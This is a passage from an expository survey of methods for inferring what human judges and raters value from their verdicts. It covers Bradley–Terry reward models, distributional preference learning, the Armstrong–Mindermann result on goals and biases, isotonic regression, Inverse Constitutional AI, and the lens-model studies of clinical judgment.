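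The ranking therefore depends on which items people compared. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater and three answers to a prompt. Raising the share of the third answer in the comparison data from 2 to 4 percent swaps the other two in the ranking, even with unlimited data. The paper reports the same sensitivity with scores estimated from a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. When alternatives were sampled evenly, the response with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a moderate change in the sampling put another response first.

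Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches the order of the mean scores if hidden context only adds independent noise to each item's score and the noise has the same well-behaved distribution for every item. Ordinary slips of attention might satisfy this condition, but a minority's strong views about one particular item do not.

Verdicts given under conflicting instructions don't satisfy this condition either. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers, some labelled for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1 percent for one trained on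 both sets without being told which instruction applied. To deal with such conflicts, they developed distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each item instead of a single score.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when its assumptions fail

The Borda theorem gives the order of the fitted scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) also describes the fitted probabilities. It starts from the share of people who prefer one item to the other in each pair in the data, without assuming that underlying scores exist.

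A Bradley–Terry model can match these shares exactly only if each item has a positive number h such that the odds of preferring a to b equal h(a)/h(b). The odds for a over c must then equal the odds for a over b times the odds for b over c. In the three-item example, those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the odds for a over c should be 13.5 to 1, or about 93 percent. The actual figure is 60 percent, so no set of scores can reproduce all three shares.

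Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then settles on the closest probabilities the formula allows. For each pair, the distance between the actual share p and the fitted probability q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The fit minimises the average of D over all pairs, counting each pair as often as it appears in the data. Statisticians call this a projection onto the Bradley–Terry family. For the three items, it gives these results:

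| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | 60% | 46% |
| a preferred to c | 60% | 74% |
| b preferred to c | 90% | 76% |

The model is wrong about every pair, and it picks the wrong winner in the first. The average depends on how often each pair appears, so collecting the comparison of *a* with *b* twice as often as the others would move *a* to first place, even if the raters' views stayed the same.

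Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on simulated comparisons. They made one set that followed the Bradley–Terry formula and one that did not but had the same closest fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the predicted target in both cases. The average error in the fitted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More data can bring the model closer to its target but cannot remove the error that comes from using the wrong formula.

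Pukdee and colleagues also suggest a way to check in advance whether the formula is appropriate. It is appropriate if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two sources that work independently. It may not be if developers make the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Independence is sufficient but not necessary, and Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test on long texts.

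Even when the formula holds perfectly, the scores have no fixed zero. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the zero can also differ between prompts, so a reward model's score of 7 for a poem and 4 for a medical answer doesn't show that raters thought the poem was better. The same problem arises if the items fall into two groups and nobody compares an item in one group with an item in the other.

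Comparisons between items don't fix the zero point of a group's scores, which limits how developers can combine groups of raters. Suppose one group's scores for items a and b are 3 and 1, and another group's are 0 and 1. A rule that picks the item with the higher worst score chooses b. Adding 10 to both of the second group's scores changes none of that group's predicted choices, but the rule now chooses a. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem. They recommend the plain average across raters, but they also show that no method can learn it from anonymous comparisons.

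A Bradley–Terry score summarizes how much people like an item, but not why. Explaining the scores with recorded cues is subject to the same omitted-variable bias as with the two doctors.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

So far the missing information has been about the cases or the raters. A different ambiguity remains even if we know every cue and can predict the judge's verdict on every possible case. For example, two magistrates could detain exactly the same defendants before trial while using different risk estimates and thresholds. One estimates the risk of absconding correctly and detains anyone above 20 percent. The other doubles every risk, up to a maximum of 100 percent, and detains anyone whose risk seems to be above 40 percent.

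A model could learn their shared rule perfectly, including the effect of each cue, but no one could tell from it whether the magistrate tolerates little risk or overestimates it. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model that keeps the magistrate's goals and corrects the mistakes. Such a model would release defendants whose true risk is between 20 and 40 percent if the magistrate overestimates risk, and would change nothing if the magistrate is accurate but strict.

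Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is then p(R). For any behaviour and any goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals. The proof is almost trivial, because a planner can ignore the goals and always output the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the result already assumes complete knowledge of the behaviour.

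Most of these explanations seem absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simple ones. Scientists do this all the time when several theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They then construct three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person has no goals, and the planner outputs the observed behaviour regardless.
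- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly.
- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they pursue it as badly as possible.

Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of these three pairs needs only a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so all three must be close to as simple as possible, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one in which those few lines are short.

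A further construction takes whatever explanation we think is correct, reverses all its goals, and replaces its planner with one that reverses any goals it receives before acting on them. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. A preference for simplicity would therefore hardly distinguish a magistrate who wants defendants to appear at trial from one who wants them to abscond and is systematically bad at making that happen.

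To conclude that favouring simpler explanations actually misleads us, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be more complex than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is, because human biases are intricate, people and cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple way to extract goals from behaviour despite centuries of trying.

The weakest part of the argument is the conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is not the simplest one. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated account of someone's goals and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. The history of failed attempts to find a short program is also weak evidence, since people could fail to find one that exists. But even if the conjecture is false and the sensible explanation is the simplest, its reverse would be nearly as simple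 and would imply the opposite recommendations.

### What additional assumptions and data can do

People often agree when they infer someone else's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they tend to make. They argue that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Several researchers have tried to work out how little we need to assume.

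Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because the reversed explanation could hold in every task, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that we already know the person's goals in some of the tasks. With known goals, a neural network can first learn how the person plans and then use this to infer the goals in the remaining tasks.

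Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some of these people gave in to nearby temptations, planned only a few steps ahead or misjudged the chance of slipping. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was a less exact planner than a standard algorithm, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. They conclude that a mixture of learning and explicit knowledge of human biases is needed for the foreseeable future. Because the obstacle in these tests was the network's inexact planning, the results don't show that the assumptions themselves were inadequate.

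The assumption of near-optimal reasoning would favour the accurate, strict magistrate even if the real one exaggerated risks. The assumption of known goals, by contrast, would let us gather evidence. We could ask both magistrates to estimate the risk for past defendants and pay them for accuracy, and the exaggeration would show up in the estimates. We would still have to assume that they estimate risk the same way in court.

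Evidence about the process of reasoning could also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be taking his confident manner as a sign that he has the better hand. We could tell which by checking whether her algorithm calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent. That is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

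Changing how raters give their verdicts can be enough to show why they disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers anonymous raters who have to choose one of two items. A 50–50 split could mean that half the raters firmly prefer one item and half the other, that every rater has weak and changeable preferences, or that nobody has a preference and they all guessed because they had to choose. The choices are the same in all three cases, so the data identify only the average preference.

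Asking the same raters twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts. If τ is the variance between raters in their average answer, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1, then

τ = 2 × (disagreement between different raters − disagreement of raters with themselves)

If two different raters disagree half the time and raters contradict themselves 10 percent of the time, τ is 0.8 out of a possible 1, so most of the disagreement is lasting. Asking raters the same question again cannot distinguish changeable preferences from forced guesses, because both produce inconsistent answers. Letting raters decline to choose does distinguish them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related conclusion by Chidambaram and colleagues, that choices between two items may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences, and that three-way feedback can help.

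The formula for τ assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's lasting views. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it would look more certain than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data that satisfied their assumptions, so they did not measure this effect.

Knowing which comparisons came from the same rater also helps when the aim is an average across raters. Shirali and colleagues show that two comparisons from each rater allow an approximate correction. If every type of rater labels every comparison, a method that trains the chatbot directly on the choices can reach the right answer, but they prove that any such method must discard all the comparisons on which the types disagree to be sure of doing so. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation.

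The table lists what each assumption or kind of data makes it possible to recover.

| Assumption or data | What can be recovered | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is a weighted sum, the data include every cue, and no cue is an exact combination of the others | The weight of each cue | Why the judge uses those weights |
| The verdict is a weighted sum, and the unrecorded cues are uncorrelated with the recorded ones | The weights of the recorded cues | What the unrecorded cues are |
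| The same judge rates the same cases twice, independently | How much of the unexplained variation is stable | Which cue causes it, and whether it distorts the other weights |
| Ratings on a scale that all raters use alike | The mean rating of each item | Who holds which view, if the ratings are anonymous |
| Comparisons in which hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every item | The order of the mean scores | The size of the gaps, unless the form of the noise is known |
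| The Bradley–Terry formula holds, and comparisons link all the items | The scores, apart from a constant | The reasons behind the scores |
| The Bradley–Terry formula fails | The closest fit to the pairs that people compared | The actual choice probabilities |
| Repeated choices by the same raters, with the option to decline | Average preference, lasting disagreement and the share of non-answers | Why raters disagree or decline |
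| The judge reasons in the same way across tasks, and the goals are known in some of them | In principle, the judge's biases, and from these the goals in other tasks | Whether the judge really reasons the same way in each task |

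## Simulated judges whose rules are known

The proofs mostly require unlimited data and a judge who fits their assumptions exactly. To test a method with a few hundred verdicts, or with a judge who breaks the assumptions, researchers can simulate the judge. They write a rule, apply it to a set of cases, usually add some random error, fit a model to the resulting verdicts, and compare the model with the rule. Tien and colleagues could tell that their feeding robot had learned the wrong rule because they had written the true one.

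Only a simulated judge lets researchers score recovery directly, because nobody has a written copy of a real person's rule. Success on an invented rule shows that a method can work, but it is no evidence that people follow such rules, and the researcher may have picked a rule that suits the method. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot recover a simple rule from clean data is unlikely to recover a person's rule from messy data.

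### Rules that only have to rise

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study judges who rate several aspects of a case, such as the soundness and novelty of a paper under review, and then give an overall score. Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher rating on one aspect never lowers the overall score. Such a rule, which statisticians call isotonic, can include thresholds and aspects that matter only in combination.

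Kitch and Shah prove that for some isotonic rules, even the best weighted sum has an error of the same order as random guessing. This remains true if the researcher transforms each rating, transforms the total and adds products of ratings. A plain weighted sum can fail because it uses the same weights for weak and strong papers. If a reviewer prefers a paper rated 1 for soundness and 2 for novelty to one rated 2 and 1, the sum can match that choice only by giving novelty the larger weight, so it must also rank 3 and 4 above 4 and 3. A real reviewer might care more about novelty in weak papers and more about soundness in strong ones.

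A similar theorem about rankings shows that, for some isotonic rules, any formula that adds up transformed ratings puts a fixed fraction of all pairs of cases in the wrong order. Both theorems describe worst cases and don't give the size of the error, so they don't show how wrong a weighted sum is for a typical judge.

The fitted weights can also reverse the order of importance, even when the verdicts contain no random error. Kitch and Shah prove this for a weighted sum without a starting value, but it can happen with one too. In this invented example, a marker gives a full point to essays that have both reasons and a clear style, and almost nothing to the rest:

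| Number of essays | Gives reasons | Clear style | Marker's score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | yes | no | 0 | 0.36 |
| 40 | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | no | no | 0 | −0.36 |

This marker scores an essay with only style slightly higher than one with only reasons, but least squares puts a weight of 0.72 on reasons and 0.55 on style. Only ten essays have reasons without style, so overrating them barely worsens the overall fit. Adding more essays in the same proportions would not change the weights. Kitch and Shah warn that this could have affected a 2023 study by Lane and colleagues, though they don't show that it did. That study compared regression weights and concluded that evaluators with narrower expertise put more weight on novelty.

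### A method that can bend away from a weighted sum

One remedy is isotonic regression, which looks for the increasing function with the smallest squared error. It needs more data than a weighted sum, because it has to estimate a score for every combination of ratings. Kitch and Shah combine the two methods and let the data decide how far to depart from a weighted sum:

1. Set aside a random quarter of the verdicts for validation.
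2. On the other three quarters, find an increasing function f and a weighted sum g that together minimise

   average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²

Here x is a combination of ratings and y is the judge's overall score. The first average is over all the verdicts, and the second counts each distinct combination once. The penalty λ controls how closely f must follow the weighted sum. When λ is zero, f can take any increasing shape, and when λ is infinite, f must be a weighted sum. Predictions that fall outside the scale are set to its nearest end. For a combination that is missing from the data, the prediction is the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores that would keep the function increasing, or the weighted sum if λ is infinite. The fit and these adjustments are repeated for 20 values of λ. The function is then fitted again on all the verdicts, using the λ that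 gave the smallest error on the validation quarter.

If the true rule is a weighted sum, the method's worst-case error is at most a constant multiple of the error of ordinary linear regression. For any other increasing rule, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of verdicts grows, as long as every combination of ratings has some chance of appearing. The guarantee weakens quickly with more aspects. Ignoring slower-changing terms, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many verdicts with two aspects and 64 times as many with six.

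Kitch and Shah tested the method on simulated judges who rated two aspects from 1 to 5 and each followed one of three rules from economics. The table shows each rule's output, from 0 to 1, when both aspects have equal weight.

| Rule | How it combines the ratings | Ratings 5 and 2 | Ratings 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Leontief | The lower of the two weighted ratings | 0.40 | 0.60 |
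| Cobb–Douglas | Product of the ratings, each raised to a power | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The simulations used random weights, added errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the scores, and included 50 trials at each of ten sample sizes. For linear judges, the new method and linear regression had very similar errors, even with 50 verdicts. For the other two rules, linear regression stopped improving at around 400 verdicts, while the new method's error kept falling. With the Leontief rule, linear regression's average error was about 1.2 times the new method's at 50 verdicts and more than 13 times at 1,000.

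These conditions favoured the method. Two aspects with five possible ratings each make only 25 combinations, so 1,000 verdicts provide about 40 per combination. Six aspects would make 15,625 combinations. The simulated judges also used only recorded cues, and the method does not protect against the omitted-variable bias that affected the two doctors. The method also would not suit a marker who dislikes both very short and very long essays, because that marker's approval does not always rise with length.

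The fitted function has no single weight for each aspect. To learn how much novelty matters, a researcher has to vary the novelty rating while holding the other ratings fixed, and the answer may depend on the values chosen for them. For a Leontief judge, no list of weights would be correct. Real judges may well use non-linear rules too. Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should get a donated kidney, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. They also apply their method to hotel ratings and peer reviews, where nobody knows the true rule.

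### Predicting a spread of scores

The simulated reviewers' verdicts depended only on recorded ratings and random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for judges whose verdicts also depend on hidden context. It gives each item a distribution of scores, which is meant to show how the score varies with that context.

In one version the distribution is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, both of which the model learns for each item. The probability that item a beats item b is then

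P(a beats b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a leads by one point and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins about 92 percent of the time. If both are 2, it wins about 64 percent. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Training minimises the average of −log P, as with a Bradley–Terry model. The spread doesn't represent a shortage of data, so it need not disappear when the data are unlimited.

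The researchers first tried the method on items numbered from 0 to 1, with a hidden coin flip determining some of the scores. Below 0.8, an item's score always equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, the score is either twice the number or zero, depending on the coin. The mean score therefore equals the item's number everywhere, and a model that recovered the means would rank item 0.9 above item 0.7. But item 0.9 has a Borda count of only 0.5, because it loses to most items whenever its score is zero, while item 0.7 has a Borda count of 0.8. The ordinary model closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. The distributional model gave wide spreads to the items above 0.8, whose scores depend on the coin.

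This shows that the method can locate the effect of a hidden variable, but the proof that comparisons cannot always reveal the order of the means still applies. The formula also assumes that the two items' scores vary independently, whereas in a real comparison one rater judges both items in the same mood and with the same instructions.

Their second test returned to the chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. Nobody knows these raters' full rules, but the researchers knew which instruction each rater had followed and withheld it from the model. To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated

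r² = variance of the items' means / (variance of the means + average variance within items)

A value of 1 would mean that hidden context has no effect on the scores.

| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness choices | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without the instruction | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the instructions lowered r² in both versions, so the method detected that something was missing. But a single value is hard to interpret, because r² was 0.53 both for mixed data in one version and for harmlessness choices alone in the other. The measure also doesn't show what the hidden variable is.

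The spread can be useful even when nobody knows its cause. An answer that helps a user do something harmful should have a wide distribution, since it scores well under one instruction and badly under the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore ranked answers by the score at the first percentile of the distribution. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets about −2.7, and one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about −0.2. On the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer in 13.4 percent of cases with this ranking, down from 32.1 percent. Its accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts stayed at 66.2 percent. The improvement came from ranking by the low percentile, since the distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model (25.1 percent) when answers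 were ranked by their means.

### Judges with hidden specialities

When the data show which judge made each comparison, a model can estimate how the judges differ. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, split each judge's score for an item into two parts:

score of item i for judge k = γₖ × μᵢ + uₖ × vᵢ

The item's consensus score is μ, and γ measures how strongly the judge responds to it. The second product, uv, describes systematic disagreement. For computer code, v might be high for programs that are correct but plainly presented, and u might be positive for expert programmers and negative for other judges. The model can include several such products. The scores then go into the Bradley–Terry formula.

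Yu and colleagues tested the model on nine simulated judges who did not follow this formula. Each judge made 4,800 comparisons among 12 items. Of the comparisons, 65 percent concerned coding and 35 percent maths, but the data did not include the subject of each comparison. Six judges were reliable on maths and almost guessed on coding, while the other three were reliable on coding and almost guessed on maths. Item A was 1.3 points better than item B at coding, and B was 0.8 points better at maths. A had the higher score averaged over judges and tasks, but it won only 49 percent of its comparisons with B because most of the judges were reliable only on maths.

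| Model | Runs that ranked A above B, out of 50 | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 48 | 71.4% |
| Without the disagreement term | 35 | 54.2% |
| One Bradley–Terry model for all judges | 0 | 55.1% |

Predictive accuracy may be a poor guide to recovery. Of the two simpler models, the single Bradley–Terry model predicted slightly better but never found the intended order, while the model without the disagreement term found it in 35 runs.

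The intended order, though, depends on how the researchers defined the better item. They used the higher average score, and the three coding judges' strong reactions outweighed the six maths judges' in that average. If the better item is instead the one that wins more comparisons, the single Bradley–Terry model gave the right order.

The full model did not recover the judges' rule either. In 49 of the 50 runs, a check on held-out data selected exactly one disagreement term, which fits the single contrast between coding and maths. But the model could not identify which comparisons were about coding, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it approximates the mixture of tasks but cannot separate them.

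### Recovering principles in words

All these methods return numbers that someone has to interpret, whereas *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover criteria as sentences. The researchers give a large language model pairs of texts with the judge's choices and ask it for principles that might explain each choice. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program keeps the principles with the highest scores, counting the choices each one gets right minus those it gets wrong. The final list usually has five principles. To test it, the researchers ask a language model to follow the list and choose between the texts again.

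The tests used three sets of 30 answer pairs, each built from three known rules with ten pairs per rule. In the first set, the judge had arbitrary preferences about pets, colours and ice cream. In the second, it preferred truthful, helpful and polite answers, and in the third, it had the opposite preferences. All three tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and averaged the results over six runs.

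| Rules behind the choices | Agreement without a list | Agreement with the recovered list |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary preferences | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

Findeis and colleagues used the same 30 pairs to find the principles and to test them, so these figures don't measure how well the principles work on new cases. The figures also don't show how many rules the method recovered. The researchers report that the lists often correspond closely to the rules but give no count. They print the best, median and worst list for each set, so readers can make a rough count.

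For the arbitrary preferences, the best list covers all three rules, favouring cats, lemon ice cream and the colour blue. The paper describes the colour rule as green over blue, but this is probably a slip, because a list favouring blue could hardly have reproduced 29 of the 30 choices if the rule favoured green. The median list also covers all three, if "a citrus flavor option" counts as lemon. The worst list names only cats clearly. It has "a tangy treat for refreshment" in place of lemon and "stability and confidence in clothing choice" in place of blue. These proxies presumably came from the wording of the sample texts.

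For the reversed rules, the best list again covers all three, including a preference for inaccurate information. The median and worst lists don't mention accuracy, so they cover at most two of the rules. Findeis and colleagues suggest that agreement can stay high anyway because a few principles that favour bad answers may lead the language model to reverse its usual choices, even on pairs that none of the principles cover.

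On the arbitrary preferences, agreement rose as the method was allowed more principles, from 52 percent with one to 75 percent with three, 87 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. Three would have been enough if the method had found exactly the right ones. A small reward model trained on the same pairs reproduced every choice in all three sets, but it produced no principles to compare with the rules.

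## Laboratory tasks in which every cue is recorded

A researcher studying a human judge can control what the judge sees. In a typical policy-capturing study, the judge rates a hundred or more people using the same short list of facts about each. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the method to a 1923 article in which Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested using weighted sums to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind".

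### Why the judge may see only the recorded cues

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set three conditions for a study of this kind: the judge gets the same set of variables for every patient, the variables are numbers or categories, and each variable at least puts the patients in order, as a symptom rating from mild to severe does. These conditions exclude interviews and other unstructured impressions. Hoffman accepted that such impressions might matter in real diagnoses, but argued that nobody could measure their contribution when the information varied from one patient to the next. His conditions remove the problem of the two doctors with identical records, because a judge who never sees the patient can't respond to the patient's looks.

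The conditions also make it easier to interpret what a model fails to explain. In one of Hoffman's examples, judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated the same people again several days later. One judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88, which puts the noise ceiling at about √0.88 = 0.94. The weighted sum reached 0.95, which matches the ceiling within sampling error. A second judge was almost as consistent, with a ceiling of 0.91, but the weighted sum reached only 0.83. After correction for inconsistency, about 18 percent of the variance in this judge's ratings remained unexplained. Since the judge had only the nine cues, this remainder probably came from combining them in some way other than a weighted sum. The true remainder could be smaller if the judge remembered some of the first ratings and repeated them.

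### A weight for a cue the judge never saw

Hoffman also warned against taking regression weights at face value. Suppose a researcher has two cues, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The first correlates with the verdict at r₁ = 0.4, the second has no correlation with it (r₂ = 0), and the two cues correlate with each other at r₁₂ = 0.707. Least squares gives these weights:

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

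β₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) = −0.283 / 0.5 = −0.566

The second cue gets a large negative weight, −0.566, although it has no correlation with the verdict. Statisticians call such a cue a suppressor. It improves the prediction by cancelling a part of the first cue that is unrelated to the verdict. Hoffman points out that the weight would be the same even if the judge had never seen the second cue, because the formula uses only the three correlations.

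Suppose an interviewer rates people's intelligence from a conversation and responds only to their vocabulary. The data file contains a written test score, which depends equally on vocabulary and reading speed, and a separate measure of speed. Subtracting speed from the test score leaves a purer measure of vocabulary, so a regression of the ratings on these two measures gives speed a negative weight. Anyone who took that weight as part of the interviewer's policy would wrongly conclude that the interviewer marks down fast readers.

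Hoffman's remedy was to replace each β with a relative weight:

w = β × r / R²

Here r is the cue's correlation with the verdict, and R² is the share of the variance in the verdicts that the whole model explains. The relative weights add up to 1. In the example R² is 0.32, so the first cue gets 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.32 = 1 and the suppressor gets 0. A cue that correlates with the verdict only because it correlates with another cue also gets 0. If a judge rates pupils on their school record and ignores their fathers' IQ, the father's IQ gets no relative weight, however closely it is related to the school record.

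But relative weights can hide a cue that the judge uses. Suppose the interviewer sees both the test score and the measure of speed, and corrects the score for speed, so that the rating is 0.8 × score − 0.566 × speed plus random error. The three correlations are the same as before, and speed again gets a relative weight of 0, but this time the regression weight is the correct one. We can choose between the two weights only if we know what the interviewer saw.

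Relative weights also depend on the cases being judged. A judge who always counts one cue twice as much as another has relative weights of 0.80 and 0.20 if the cues are uncorrelated, but 0.71 and 0.29 if they correlate at 0.5. Comparing two judges by their relative weights therefore makes sense only if both have rated similar cases.

### What "paramorphic" means

Hoffman argued that even a model that fits perfectly does not reveal the judge's mental process. If a judge's ratings follow X + Y, they also follow √(X² + Y² + 2XY), because the two formulas are equal whenever the sum is positive. A researcher therefore cannot use the ratings to choose between them.

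Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. A fitted model is like the chemical formula, which is correct and useful for predictions but does not determine the crystal structure. Dawes later explained the term as meaning that judges do not compute a weighted sum, although a weighted sum can simulate them. Hoffman claimed only that we do not know how completely or accurately the model represents the judge's process, which allows for judges who do add up the cues.

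In one of Hoffman's examples, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and described a complicated method, in which some scales mattered only in pairs and middling scores hardly counted. Hoffman turned the description into a model that included two products of scales and gave extra weight to extreme scores. The model correlated with the ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum of the scales reached 0.91. Hoffman acknowledged that this was one psychologist and one translation of a verbal description into a formula, so a better translation might have outperformed the weighted sum.

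### The lens model equation

When the outcome is known, researchers can fit one weighted sum to the judge's verdicts and another to the outcomes, using the same cues for both. This approach comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose "lens model" pictures the cues as a lens between the judge and the world. The lens model equation splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

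- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between verdicts and outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them. It measures how far a weighted sum of these cues can predict the outcome.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum fitted to them, which is the model of the judge.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as a good predictor of the outcome would.
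- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the parts of the verdicts and the outcomes that the weighted sums fail to predict.

Researchers often call Rₛ the judge's consistency, which can mislead because random error is not the only thing that lowers it. A rule that is not a weighted sum also lowers Rₛ, even if the judge applies it the same way every time. C is above zero if the judge combines the cues in a non-linear way that helps to predict the outcome, or knows something useful that the data omit. Under Hoffman's conditions, only non-linear use of the cues or chance can make C positive.

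The equation also gives the accuracy of the model of the judge. Replacing the verdicts with the model's predictions makes Rₛ equal to 1, so the second term disappears and G × Rₑ remains. The model is therefore more accurate than the judge if

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is the gain from removing the part of the verdicts that a weighted sum does not capture, and the right side is the loss of whatever was useful in that part.

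### Clinicians against their own models

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) applied the equation to judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected in the 1950s. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some of them trainees, had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. The outcome to be predicted was the hospital's diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 MMPI scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and compared how well the clinician and the model predicted the diagnosis. He did the same for the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings.

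| | Typical clinician | Average of 29 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the ratings (rₐ) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the model (G × Rₑ) | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Match between the weights (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Predictability of the diagnosis (Rₑ) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Fit of the model to the ratings (Rₛ) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of the leftovers (C) | 0.08 | 0.13 |

For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate than the clinician. When Goldberg fitted the models to about 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, the model was more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

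A model that imitates a person can outperform that person because the weighted sum keeps their average tendency and drops their random errors, which are unrelated to the diagnosis. A tired or distracted clinician rates some patients too high and others too low, and this weakens the correlation between ratings and diagnoses. The model also loses the clinician's useful non-linear judgement. For the typical clinician in the table, removing random error raises the correlation by about 0.07 and losing non-linear judgement lowers it by about 0.05, so the model is slightly more accurate.

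Averaging the clinicians' judgments removes much of the same error, because their slips rarely coincide, and this leaves less for a model to remove. The gain falls to about 0.04 while the loss stays at about 0.05, so the model's advantage disappears.

The result is weak evidence of how the clinicians reasoned. Removing random error improves any score that has some relation to the outcome. The clinicians could have used thresholds, memories of similar patients or a weighted sum, and an error-free approximation might have outperformed them whichever they used. Their accuracy also partly measures their agreement with other clinicians, because hospital staff had the MMPI results when they made the diagnosis for at least 469 of the patients.

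### Averages over many studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, with 259 tasks and almost 320,000 verdicts. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined 31 studies, left out tasks in which judges received feedback, and corrected the results for measurement error.

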